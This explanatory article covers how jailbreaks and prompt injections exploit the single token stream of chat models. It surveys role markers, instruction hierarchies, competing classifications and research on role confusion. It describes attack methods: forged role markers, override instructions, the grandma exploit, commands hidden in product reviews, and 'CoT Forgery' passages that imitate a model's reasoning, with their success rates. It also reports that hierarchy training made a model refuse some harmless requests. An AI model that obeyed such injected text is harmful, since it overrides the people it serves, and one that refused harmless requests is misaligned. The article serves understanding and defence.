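# Jailbreaks that exploit the mixing of system prompts and user text, and their relation to prompt injection

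## What does a model receive when a user types a message?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. In a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides a developer's or user's instructions because the model treats that text as an instruction. Both attacks require only a way to put text in front of the model, not access to the provider's computers. Much of what they have in common comes from the form in which that text reaches the model.

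An online shop, for example, might have a customer assistant on its website. The shop's developer rents the model from a provider, the company that trained it and set its safety rules. Before any customer arrives, the developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation that customers do not normally see. In it, the developer instructs the model to answer questions about orders and products and to offer no discount above 10%. No other software checks the discounts. The developer also includes a confidential note about a supplier, so that the assistant does not promise goods that will soon run out, and instructs the model to keep the note from customers. The provider has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a bomb, and the developer wrote nothing on that subject.

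### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the whole conversation as one continuous string, although the user sees separate messages in a chat window. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows the two views of a short conversation side by side. The string contains the system prompt, user messages, tool results, and the model's own earlier answers and reasoning. Apart from its weights, the numerical parameters fixed by training, the model has no other source of information about the conversation. If someone deletes a turn from the string, the model has no record of that exchange, and if someone rewrites one of its earlier answers, it continues from the altered version.

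A common notation for the model's input is C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, uses s for the system prompt, u for the user's message and d for the data segments, which may include retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs or stored memories. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as material to work on. The actual input has no built-in separation like the commas in this notation, and any part of it can in principle affect what the model does next.

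Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A chat template is a fixed format that turns separate messages into one token sequence. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the template writes an opening marker, the name of a role, the text and a closing marker for each message. The opening marker and role name together serve as a role marker, which labels the text that follows as coming from the system prompt, the user, the assistant or a tool. The exact format varies from model to model.

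In the shop example, the sequence starts with a system block, which consists of an opening marker, the word for the system role, the developer's instructions (including the discount cap and the supplier note), and a closing marker. A user block follows with the customer's question about a late parcel. If the model requests an order lookup, the shop's software runs the query and appends the result in a tool block. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also has a block for those steps. The template then opens an assistant block without closing it, and the model fills it by predicting one token at a time. When the customer writes again, the software adds the new message to the end and resubmits the whole sequence.

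Labels made of ordinary text would be easy to forge. A customer could type a closing marker, an opening marker and the word for the system role, and the rest of the message would look like the developer's instructions. Edelman and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text entered in a website's form runs as a database command, and they note that engineers knew of the risk as early as the creation of ChatGPT. Engineers addressed it with special tokens, reserved vocabulary items that only the chat template is supposed to be able to insert. If a customer types the same characters, the tokenizer breaks them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives a different input even though the text looks identical on a screen. For example, Ye and colleagues explain that a reasoning tag typed to Claude may reach the model as a bracket, a word and another bracket. This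 protection holds for hosted services, but someone who runs a model on their own machine also controls the template and can insert any marker they like.

Only the boundary has this protection. In many templates, the role name that follows it is an ordinary word, the same token the model receives when a customer writes "user" in a sentence, and it is a label only because of its position. A model could still work out who wrote each part of the sequence by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer network could do this reliably. Large models do not do it reliably, and their mistakes about which role a text belongs to are called role confusion.

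### How roles came about

People began using roles to get answers from language models, not as a security boundary. Ye and colleagues trace roles back to the period of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. Asked what one plus one makes, it might reply by asking what two plus two makes, since lists of sums are a common sort of text. People found that they could get an answer by formatting the question as a dialogue, with "User:" before it and "Assistant:" after it. The training data contained many dialogues, in which the words after the second label are usually a reply.

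With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI turned the typed labels into markers that software inserted and users could no longer edit. Engineers added more roles as they needed them. The tool role first held the results of simple function calls. Later, agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing or sending mail, came to receive everything from the outside world through it.

The reasoning role has a similar history. When users asked models to think step by step, the models wrote their reasoning and final answer in the same stream. An answer should be short and clean, but useful reasoning is often long and full of false starts, so training that rewards one tends to penalise the other. Providers therefore put the reasoning in its own block, trained it separately, and hid it from view in most chat products.

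Training also treats text differently depending on its label. Providers score the model only on what it writes itself, not on predicting the user's words or a tool's output. They train it to take user text as a request and tool text as information for carrying it out. These few labels began as a typing habit. According to Ye and colleagues, they now signal how far to trust a text, whether it may be hostile, what persona the model has adopted so far, and whether the current passage should be polished or rough.

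### Who should outrank whom

Labels alone do not resolve conflicts between instructions. If the shop's instructions cap discounts at 10% and a customer asks for 25%, the model needs a rule for choosing between them. Providers have settled on the instruction hierarchy and train their models to apply it. Under this rule, the model should follow the instruction from the more trusted source.

OpenAI calls its version the "chain of command" and sets it out in the Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The first Model Spec, from 2024, ranked platform, developer, user and tool in that order, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level "root" and placed it above the system level, which had previously shared its rank. The order became root, system, developer,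 user, guideline. Root covers the parts of the Model Spec that nothing in a conversation can override. OpenAI keeps the system level for its own instructions, so the shop's system prompt, which a developer wrote, has developer authority despite its name.

Guidelines rank last, even though OpenAI wrote them, because they are defaults that customers and developers can change. OpenAI wants a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of these defaults. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a hard safety boundary should override a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be roasted should generally override a low-ranking policy against abuse. The provider's text therefore sits at both ends of the order, and the provider outranks the user only on the rules it has marked as fixed.

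The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. The new version keeps the order of authority, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises in three steps: OpenAI fixes the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within both. The commentator thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Model Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. One revision is relevant to attacks, because the previous text listed "harmful instructions" as a single source of risk, while the new one lists harmful instructions from users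 and developers separately from manipulation by third parties.

According to thezvi, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank. A customer who asks for answers in French and then in English should get English. The same customer should not be able to undo the discount cap with a later message, because the cap comes from a higher level.

Other providers publish their own documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution, and thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's preference for rules of action. Damianakis and Psounis combined several vendors' documents into one scale for ranking channels, which they caution is a summary and not a standard. The table shows the shop's texts alongside this scale.

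| Intended authority | Channel, after Damianakis and Psounis | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The provider's hard rules and safety training | Refusal of dangerous requests |
| Full | The provider's own system prompt | Any general instructions the provider adds |
| High | The developer's prompt and most tool definitions | The 10% cap, the order to keep the supplier note confidential |
| Medium | The user's message and personal settings | The customer's questions and requests |
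| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's earlier answers and its reasoning | Replies from earlier in the chat |
| None | Tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, text quoted inside a user message | Order records, product reviews, an email the customer pastes in |

The last row shows that a single role marker can cover text with different levels of authority. When a customer pastes an email from a courier into the chat, the template puts the whole message under the user role. The customer's own words have medium authority and the courier's have none, but no marker separates them, so the model has to infer from the wording where the email starts and ends.

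Tool output raises a similar difficulty. It has the lowest authority by default, but in October 2025 OpenAI added that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The exception is sensible, since a user who asks an agent to follow the steps in a manual wants it to follow them. It also means that a model cannot protect itself by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document. The vendors also disagree on some channels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, treats tools' descriptions of themselves as untrusted by default, whereas Damianakis and Psounis give other tool definitions the same authority as the developer's prompt.

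### Rules in the weights and rules in the text

Every row of the table except the top one describes text in the sequence. The top row describes the refusal of dangerous requests, a disposition that training has left in the model's weights and that is present in every application a developer builds on the model. The shop's developer did not write it and cannot remove it by editing the system prompt.

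The discount cap exists only as a sentence, so if the developer deletes it, the next customer gets a model with no cap. The supplier note is even more exposed. For the model to use the note, its full text must be in the input, a few hundred tokens from the customer's message, and only another sentence, a request for confidentiality, keeps it out of the answer.

Knowing who wrote a rule doesn't tell you where it sits, because providers put rules both in the prompt text and outside it. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI made the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational through a "Personality System Prompt Update", which changed the prompt text. The company's hard limits on dangerous help sit outside that text, and a conversation should not be able to change them.

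The instruction hierarchy is also stored in the model's weights. Software inserts the markers, but no program checks afterwards that the model put the developer's sentence ahead of the customer's, so the ranking holds only as far as the model has learned it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, and the company is looking into new training methods to close the gap.

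A malicious customer can therefore use the same text box to target either the refusal that the provider trained into the model or the text that the shop's developer placed ahead of the conversation, including the 10% cap and the supplier note.

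## Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

The names "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" arose separately, and standards bodies, researchers and vendors still disagree about whether one family includes the other.

### Where the terms came from

Preamble first emailed OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble had found it while using GPT-3 to sort texts into categories. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble kept the report private until 22 September, by which time others had made the attack public. Preamble researcher Jon Cefalu then claimed the discovery in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) also credits him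 with the first report. Preamble called the attack "command injection", according to PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's article on the subject.

The public learned of prompt injection in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the translation task and output a mocking phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to his instructions that the text might contain such tricks and that the model must not fall for them.

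A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Websites vulnerable to SQL injection join their own database command to whatever a visitor types, and developers of GPT-3 applications similarly joined their own prompt to the user's text.

Programmers had already fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped that OpenAI could offer something similar, with one field for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields, and that attacks in the input field still worked. In April 2023 Willison added that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the design of language models at the time.

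On 15 September 2022, a recruitment start-up launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its initial instructions and, in one exchange, to threaten to overthrow the president. Perez and Ribeiro named these two kinds of outcome the same year, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes their scheme. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the application's task with another, such as printing a chosen phrase. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to print some or all of its system prompt. Both terms apply only to attacks on an application that has its own instructions.

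The term "jailbreaking" came into use for attacks with a different target from prompt injection. In a March 2023 press account quoted by Willison (2026), it means tricking ChatGPT into behaving badly. OpenAI was then using attacks generated by another chatbot to train ChatGPT to resist such tricks. By 2024 many people were also calling jailbreaks prompt injection.

In March 2024, Willison tried to separate the terms again in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, a post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025). He describes prompt injection as a class of attacks that target applications by joining untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. He argues that an attack is not prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text. He doubted that he could still correct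 the usage.

### Goal and mechanism

Damianakis and Psounis say that a jailbreak is defined by its goal, getting refused content, and a prompt injection by its mechanism, overriding a trusted instruction. An attack can therefore be both or only one of them, just as some burglars pick locks, others climb through a window, and a person can pick a lock without stealing anything.

Their formal definition starts from the context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩ of system prompt, user message and data. The attacker writes a text x, a sequence of k tokens from the vocabulary V. A transformation T(C, x) places x either in u, which makes the injection direct, or in one of the data segments in d, which makes it indirect. The model then produces a response R, and a fixed judge decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the policy in force. The attacker seeks

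sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R ~ LLM(T(C, x)).

The abbreviation "sup" stands for supremum, here the highest success probability that texts of length k can reach or approach. The definition uses a probability because a model can give different answers to the same input.

To count as an injection, the attack must also produce a response that violates the rules in s or the original intent of u. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker, so u has no innocent intent to violate and the response must violate the rules in s. A direct attack on a model with an empty s therefore cannot be an injection. An indirect injection is still possible without a system prompt, because the attacker can override what an honest user asked for.

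A jailbreak needs only an objective O that the model was safety-trained to refuse. The definition sets no condition on s or d, so it covers a bare model as well as an application with a long system prompt. Damianakis and Psounis give examples of attacks that belong to only one of the two families. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak. The "grandma" exploit, in which a user asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to recite a dangerous recipe, is a jailbreak but not an injection when the model has no system prompt.

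### Six requests to the shop assistant

Two tests help sort attacks on the shop's assistant. The first is to remove the system prompt and check whether the attack still achieves anything. The second is to ask whose rule the answer breaks. The table applies both tests to six requests, assuming each request succeeds.

| Request | Does the attack survive without the system prompt? | Whose rule does the answer break? | Family |
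|---|---|---|---|
| A customer orders the model to ignore the cap and grant 25% off | No, because there is no cap to break | The developer's | Injection |
| A customer gets the model to reveal the supplier note | No, because the model no longer has the note | The developer's | Injection |
| A customer declares the shop's instructions void and asks for help making a bomb | Only if something in the message also defeats the trained refusal | The provider's and the developer's | Both |
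| A customer asks for the same help, disguised as a question about a product, and leaves the shop's instructions alone | Yes | The provider's | Jailbreak |
| Someone sends that disguised request to the bare model | There is no system prompt to remove | The provider's | Jailbreak |
| A seller hides a command in a product review, and the model receives it when a customer asks for a summary | Yes, if the customer's request is still there | The customer's, and sometimes the developer's | Injection |

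The discount order counts as an injection because the customer wrote it to override the developer's instruction. If a customer who doesn't know about the cap asks for 25% off and the model agrees, the instruction hierarchy has still failed and the shop loses the same money, but it would be odd to call that customer an attacker.

The developer can test the bomb request that overrides the shop's instructions by sending the same message to the model without the system prompt. If the model still complies, something in the message defeats the trained refusal, and the override was needed only to get past the shop's restriction to orders and products. In the shop, the answer breaks both the provider's and the developer's rules, so the message is both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

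The disguised request to the shop is harder to classify than the table suggests. The developer told the model to answer questions about orders and products, which can be read as a ban on everything else. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) takes this stricter view. When a customer asks a car-sales bot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics, the paper classes the request as misaligned with the bot's instructions. By that standard, any bomb-making answer from the shop's assistant also overrides the developer's instructions, and almost every jailbreak of a specialised application is also an injection. The table uses a narrower reading, in which a request disguised as a product question stays within the developer's limits.

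For the product review, removing only the shop's system prompt gives a misleading result, because the seller's command still overrides the customer's request for a summary. A better test removes every trusted instruction, including the customer's, which leaves the command with nothing to override. If the command asked for bomb-making instructions, the attack would also be a jailbreak.

The two tests also give different results when a provider writes its own rules into a prompt. In January 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt of ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. In the prompt, which Willison quotes, OpenAI told the model to refuse tasks involving gambling, alcohol, weapons and song lyrics, among other things. Someone who got Operator to place a bet would break a provider's rule, as in a jailbreak. But if that rule existed only in the prompt, removing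 the prompt would remove it, as with the shop's discount cap. The attack would then be an injection under the definitions used here, although most users would probably call it a jailbreak.

An outsider often cannot tell which label applies, because a refusal looks the same whether it comes from training or from an instruction in the system prompt. Willison gives an example of each in his 2024 post. Meta's Llama 2 resists harmful requests even without a system prompt, whereas OpenAI put many of ChatGPT's restrictions on image generation into the prompt. He concludes that an attacker can sometimes jailbreak a model through prompt injection.

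### Competing classifications

Willison's position is therefore less strict than the title of his post suggests. He wants two separate definitions but accepts that a single attack can meet both. He also notes that techniques from jailbreak research can defeat defences against injection. His example is a 2023 method that automatically generates strings of characters to overcome a model's refusals, which can also get an injection past a filter that relies on a language model to detect it. In practice his view differs little from that of Damianakis and Psounis, who treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as overlapping sets.

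Sander Schulhoff, who ran the HackAPrompt competition in attacking language models, writes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) that he used to regard jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He had found no agreed definitions when he wrote the competition's paper. A discussion on X involving Goodside, Willison and Kai Greshake, who introduced the idea of indirect injection, changed his mind. He now describes jailbreaking as an attack on a model that has no developer instructions.

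That leaves no overlap, which seems too strict. Schulhoff's own jailbreak examples target ChatGPT, which normally runs with instructions from OpenAI. Under his definition, a customer who talked the shop's assistant into giving bomb-making advice would not have jailbroken it, but sending the same words to the model without a system prompt would count as a jailbreak.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by what the attacker disguises. A jailbreak disguises a malicious request as a benign one, while a prompt injection disguises user input as system-level instructions. This distinction fits many attacks well, but not the survey's own example of goal hijacking, in which the user orders the model to ignore its previous instructions without posing as the system. It also leaves unclear what to call a forged system message that asks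 for help with a bomb, which uses the disguise of an injection to achieve the goal of a jailbreak.

Security standards have tended to treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, does this in the 2025 edition of its well-known Top 10 for LLM Applications, under the first entry, LLM01. It reports that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does the same under AML.T0054. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, grants that the grouping is logical, since both kinds of attacker manipulate a model through crafted input, but warns that it obscures differences that matter when a company chooses its defences.

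How much sense it makes to group jailbreaks with prompt injection depends on how broadly one defines injection. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* summarises the 2025 entry as covering user input that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, and it lists harmful content among the possible results. That definition is broad enough to include jailbreaks even when there is no developer's instruction to override. OWASP also writes for people who build applications, which nearly always have a system prompt, so its readers seldom encounter the clearest counterexample to the grouping, a jailbreak of a model with no system prompt.

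OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 for LLM applications on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, despite relatively few recorded incidents. Akamai's *OWASP top 10 LLM applications 2026 realistic security model* notes that the prompt injection entry now defines the attack surface more broadly.

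The 2026 edition also has an entry for what an attacker gains by prompt leaking. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that OWASP renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" to cover any text outside the user's view that an attacker can read back. The list's headings can overlap because some name methods and others name consequences. Theft of the supplier note, for example, could come under prompt injection for the method and hidden context exposure for the loss.

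NIST, the US standards agency, classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection in the January 2024 version of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which has separate sections on direct and indirect injection. Willison called this a misclassification when the report came out. The classification also treats jailbreaking, which is a goal, as a subtype of direct injection, which is a delivery route. A seller who hid a request for dangerous content in a product review would have a jailbreaker's goal but would use the indirect route, where that version of the report does not put jailbreaks. NIST has since issued a newer edition, so this describes its position in 2024. Damianakis and Psounis compared NIST, MITRE and OWASP and found little agreement beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

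Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argue that prompt injections, jailbreaks and system prompt extraction share a cause, which is that language models don't rank instructions by privilege. They compare such a model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine, so that a stranger's program has the same powers as the owner's.

The comparison fits the discount order and the product review closely, because in both a less trusted instruction displaces a more trusted one. It fits some jailbreaks less well because, as Wallace and colleagues note, jailbreaks often do not conflict with any earlier instruction. Their own example does contain such a conflict, since its system message tells the chatbot to be harmless. But a dangerous request disguised as a story and sent to a model with no system message contains only the user's instruction. The model may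 correctly identify the instruction as the user's and still fail to recognise the request as one it should refuse.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) gives partial support to the idea that jailbreaks and prompt injections have a common cause. It describes a model trained to prioritize privileged instructions, whose resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30% even though its training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from the model becoming more cautious in general.

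*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) treats injections, prompt extraction and jailbreaks as failures of a single instruction hierarchy, but only when they lead to behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Even the failures that meet this condition are not all the same problem. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt in an average of 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but followed the user's request in only 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. A model that did well on the first measure did not necessarily do well on the second.

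Of these classifications, treating jailbreaks and prompt injections as overlapping sets fits the six requests best. It includes the bare-model jailbreak, which is hard to classify if all jailbreaks count as injections, and the attack that breaks both rules at once, which Schulhoff's definition rules out. It also allows for a shared cause, because two overlapping kinds of attack can still exploit the same weakness.

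### What the label changes in practice

A company that buys the wrong kind of filter may get little protection. Willison imagines a vendor that sells "prompt injection" detection but has trained its product on jailbreaks. The filter might stop the grandmother story but let through an email that tells a personal assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. A safety filter would not normally flag that instruction, which would be legitimate if the assistant's owner had typed it. It is an attack because someone else wrote it, and a filter that examines only the wording cannot establish who the author is.

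Whether an attack is a jailbreak or a prompt injection also affects who can fix the fault. The shop's developer can enforce the 10% cap in the checkout software, where no customer's message can change it. The developer cannot retrain the provider's model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, although filters around the model may help. Both Willison and Wallace et al. stress that the possible damage from an injection depends on the application. Making a translation tool talk like a pirate does no harm, but an attacker who takes control of an assistant with access to someone's email can steal private data.

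Willison adds that the confusion leads some people to dismiss prompt injection. They object to safety filters as censorship and assume that protection against injection is more of the same. But even someone who wants a model with no refusals has reason to want an assistant that ignores instructions from strangers.

How researchers define prompt injection determines which attacks they include in a dataset. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of more than 440,000 attack instructions, leaving out benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, with no system prompt or developer rule to override. They kept techniques from jailbreak research, such as assigning the model a persona, if people also use them for injection. Their results therefore cover attempts to override instructions and don't measure how well models refuse harmful requests when there are no such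 instructions.

Whether a flaw earns a reward can depend on the same distinction. Before February 2025 Anthropic ran a two-month test of new filters around its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. Willison reports that 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task and that none succeeded. He was disappointed that Anthropic required answers to all ten, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. The terms did not cover injections that broke only a developer's rule, such as a reliable way to extract supplier notes from shop assistants.

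In his 2024 post, Willison judged the stakes of jailbreaking to be fairly low. He saw the usual risk as an embarrassing screenshot and did not think he had heard of a real crime that depended on a jailbroken model's help. Two years later, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. Its understanding was that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

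Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and described the method. Researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. In several more manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, because programmers who defend their systems make such requests every day. Anthropic called the method "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

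In Moussouris's account, the researchers did not override any developer's or user's instruction, so the episode was not an injection in Willison's sense. Whether it was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic had trained the model to refuse. If the training was meant to stop the model from finding flaws in code, the researchers bypassed it by rewording their request. If it was meant only to stop the model from helping attackers, the model was right to fix the code and should not have refused earlier.

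## Why can user text carry the authority of the system prompt?

The researchers in the Fable 5 case reworded a request, and the model had no reason to mistake who was asking. Many other attacks work because the model treats one person's words as if they had someone else's authority. For example, a customer of the shop might write a sentence that sounds like one of the developer's instructions, and the assistant might follow it as if the developer had written it. This happens partly because of the architecture of language models and partly because of what they learn in training to use as signs of authorship.

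### An architecture without privilege levels

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer. It moves information between tokens through a calculation called attention. For the token at position t, one attention unit computes

oₜ = Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ, summed over all positions i ≤ t.

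Here vᵢ is a list of numbers derived from the hidden state at position i, and the weight aₜᵢ sets how much it contributes to position t. In the standard form of attention, the weights are all positive and add up to 1, so every earlier token contributes something. The formula has no term for role, so words from the system prompt and words from the customer go through the same calculation. A role marker can affect the result only by changing the hidden states used in that calculation.

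*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) states in a heading that "There Are No Robust Privilege Levels within the LLM Input". Any input token, whether from the system prompt, the user's instruction or the data, can in principle influence every output token. The paper traces several attacks to this property. Users can get around a developer's restrictions or extract the system prompt, and third parties can override a user's instructions through retrieved content. The paper suggests training models to resist such attacks but says this may add only limited robustness, because models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

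The architecture makes these attacks possible but not inevitable, since even a small transformer could learn to read the role markers correctly. Training so often produces models that read them less reliably, and why it does so is a separate question.

### Cues that agree during training

In ordinary conversations, the system prompt comes first, user messages tend to be short requests, and tool outputs often look like database records. Edelman and colleagues argue that a model could use any of these patterns, or the role markers, and identify the author correctly in nearly every training example. Training therefore does little to make the model rely on the markers. The patterns and the markers give different answers only when someone writes a text whose style or position suggests one role and whose marker indicates another.

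Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned models to distinguish system text from user text and found that the models often relied on two shortcuts: the type of task and how close the text was to the start of the input. A model using the second shortcut would obey the shop's discount cap because it appears early, regardless of who wrote it. More varied training data only partly weakened the shortcuts, and the researchers call this approach repeated patching.

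To see how a model acquires such a shortcut, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations. Each role's tokens came from a different distribution, and the model had to respond differently to users and tools. The first training stage imitated the pretraining of real models, with roles labelled in ordinary tokens in 10% of the conversations and unlabelled in the rest. The second stage marked roles with special tokens, as chat training does. After this stage, the model handled normal conversations almost perfectly, but it treated a tool message filled with user-like tokens as if it came from a user. It attended almost entirely to nearby content rather than to the role markers.

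The researchers then trained the model on examples of this attack. It learned to resist misleading content but became vulnerable to ordinary tokens that imitated a message boundary. Its attention had moved to the most recent role name, but it did not distinguish real boundaries from imitations. An attack that combined misleading content with an imitated boundary became only slightly less successful over the course of training.

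Edelman and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a full-size model, Qwen3.5-27B, and got a similar result. When they asked the original model who had sent a passage, both kinds of false cue, imitated boundaries and misleading content, completely fooled it. Fine-tuning against one kind worked very well on new examples of that kind but gave very little protection against the other. Training on imitated boundaries did not improve accuracy on misleading content. Training on misleading content raised accuracy on a few of the imitated boundaries to 36.2%, but the imitation of Qwen's own format remained as effective as before.

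### Measuring the role that a text registers as

These experiments infer the model's cues mostly from its answers. But when a model obeys a command in a web page, its output looks the same whether it represented the command as the user's or correctly represented it as tool output and obeyed anyway. In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ye and colleagues tried to measure the cues in the model's hidden states.

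Ye and colleagues used a role probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a token's hidden state which role's markers enclose the token. To train it, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of each passage, each wrapped in the markers for a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. Because the words were the same in all five copies, only the markers could explain a difference in the hidden states. In real conversations, user text has user markers and also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn either. The researchers also left out the markers' own hidden states and used filler text to keep position from revealing the role.

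For a hidden state h, the probe computes the probability of each role r as

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σ exp(w_q·h + b_q), summed over all roles q.

Training sets the weights w and b. A token's reasoning score is the probability of the reasoning role for that token. The paper calls this score "CoTness", after "chain of thought". The other roles have equivalent scores.

Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They tested the same words with the correct markers, with no markers, and with the entire conversation inside a single user message. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

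| Markers | Reasoning text, reasoning score | User text, user score | Assistant text, assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything marked as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The paper's appendix gives 82% instead of 83% for reasoning text without markers, which doesn't affect the result. In the last condition, the reasoning text had a user score of only 2%, although it was marked throughout as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style outweighs the markers when the two conflict, so the role confusion occurs in the model's hidden states.

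The first test used only one conversation. When it was repeated on 200 conversations with four open models, user-style text inside tool markers still had user scores of 76% to 88% and tool scores below 20%. The wrong marker affected assistant-style text even less, with assistant scores of 85% to 98%.

For the system role, position mattered more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system prompt at token 100. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the very beginning had a system score near 100%, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system prompt scored about 5%. Even when a system prompt was in its normal place, the score fell quickly over the length of the prompt, which may explain why long system prompts lose priority. If the shop's developer put the discount cap at the end of a long list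 of instructions, the cap might carry little of the signal that marks it as the developer's.

### Forged reasoning

If style can substitute for a marker, an attacker gains most by imitating the reasoning role. A reasoning model acts on the conclusions in its reasoning block without working them out again, since the block would otherwise serve no purpose. Ye and colleagues designed an attack, "CoT Forgery", to test whether a model would trust outside text in the same way. The attacker writes a passage that imitates the model's reasoning and concludes that a request is permissible, then adds it to the request. The passage arrives in a user message or a tool output, so its marker correctly identifies it as outside text.

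They tested the attack on six OpenAI models, using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote each piece of forged reasoning, which the researchers sent once, without revision. Gemini also judged whether the answer supplied the harmful information. The attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to reach the attacker's goal, was between 0% and 4% for the plain requests and, according to OpenAI's own reports, for standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, it rose above 80% for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for three GPT-5 models. The average was about 60%. For models from three other companies, the rates were 74% to 92%.

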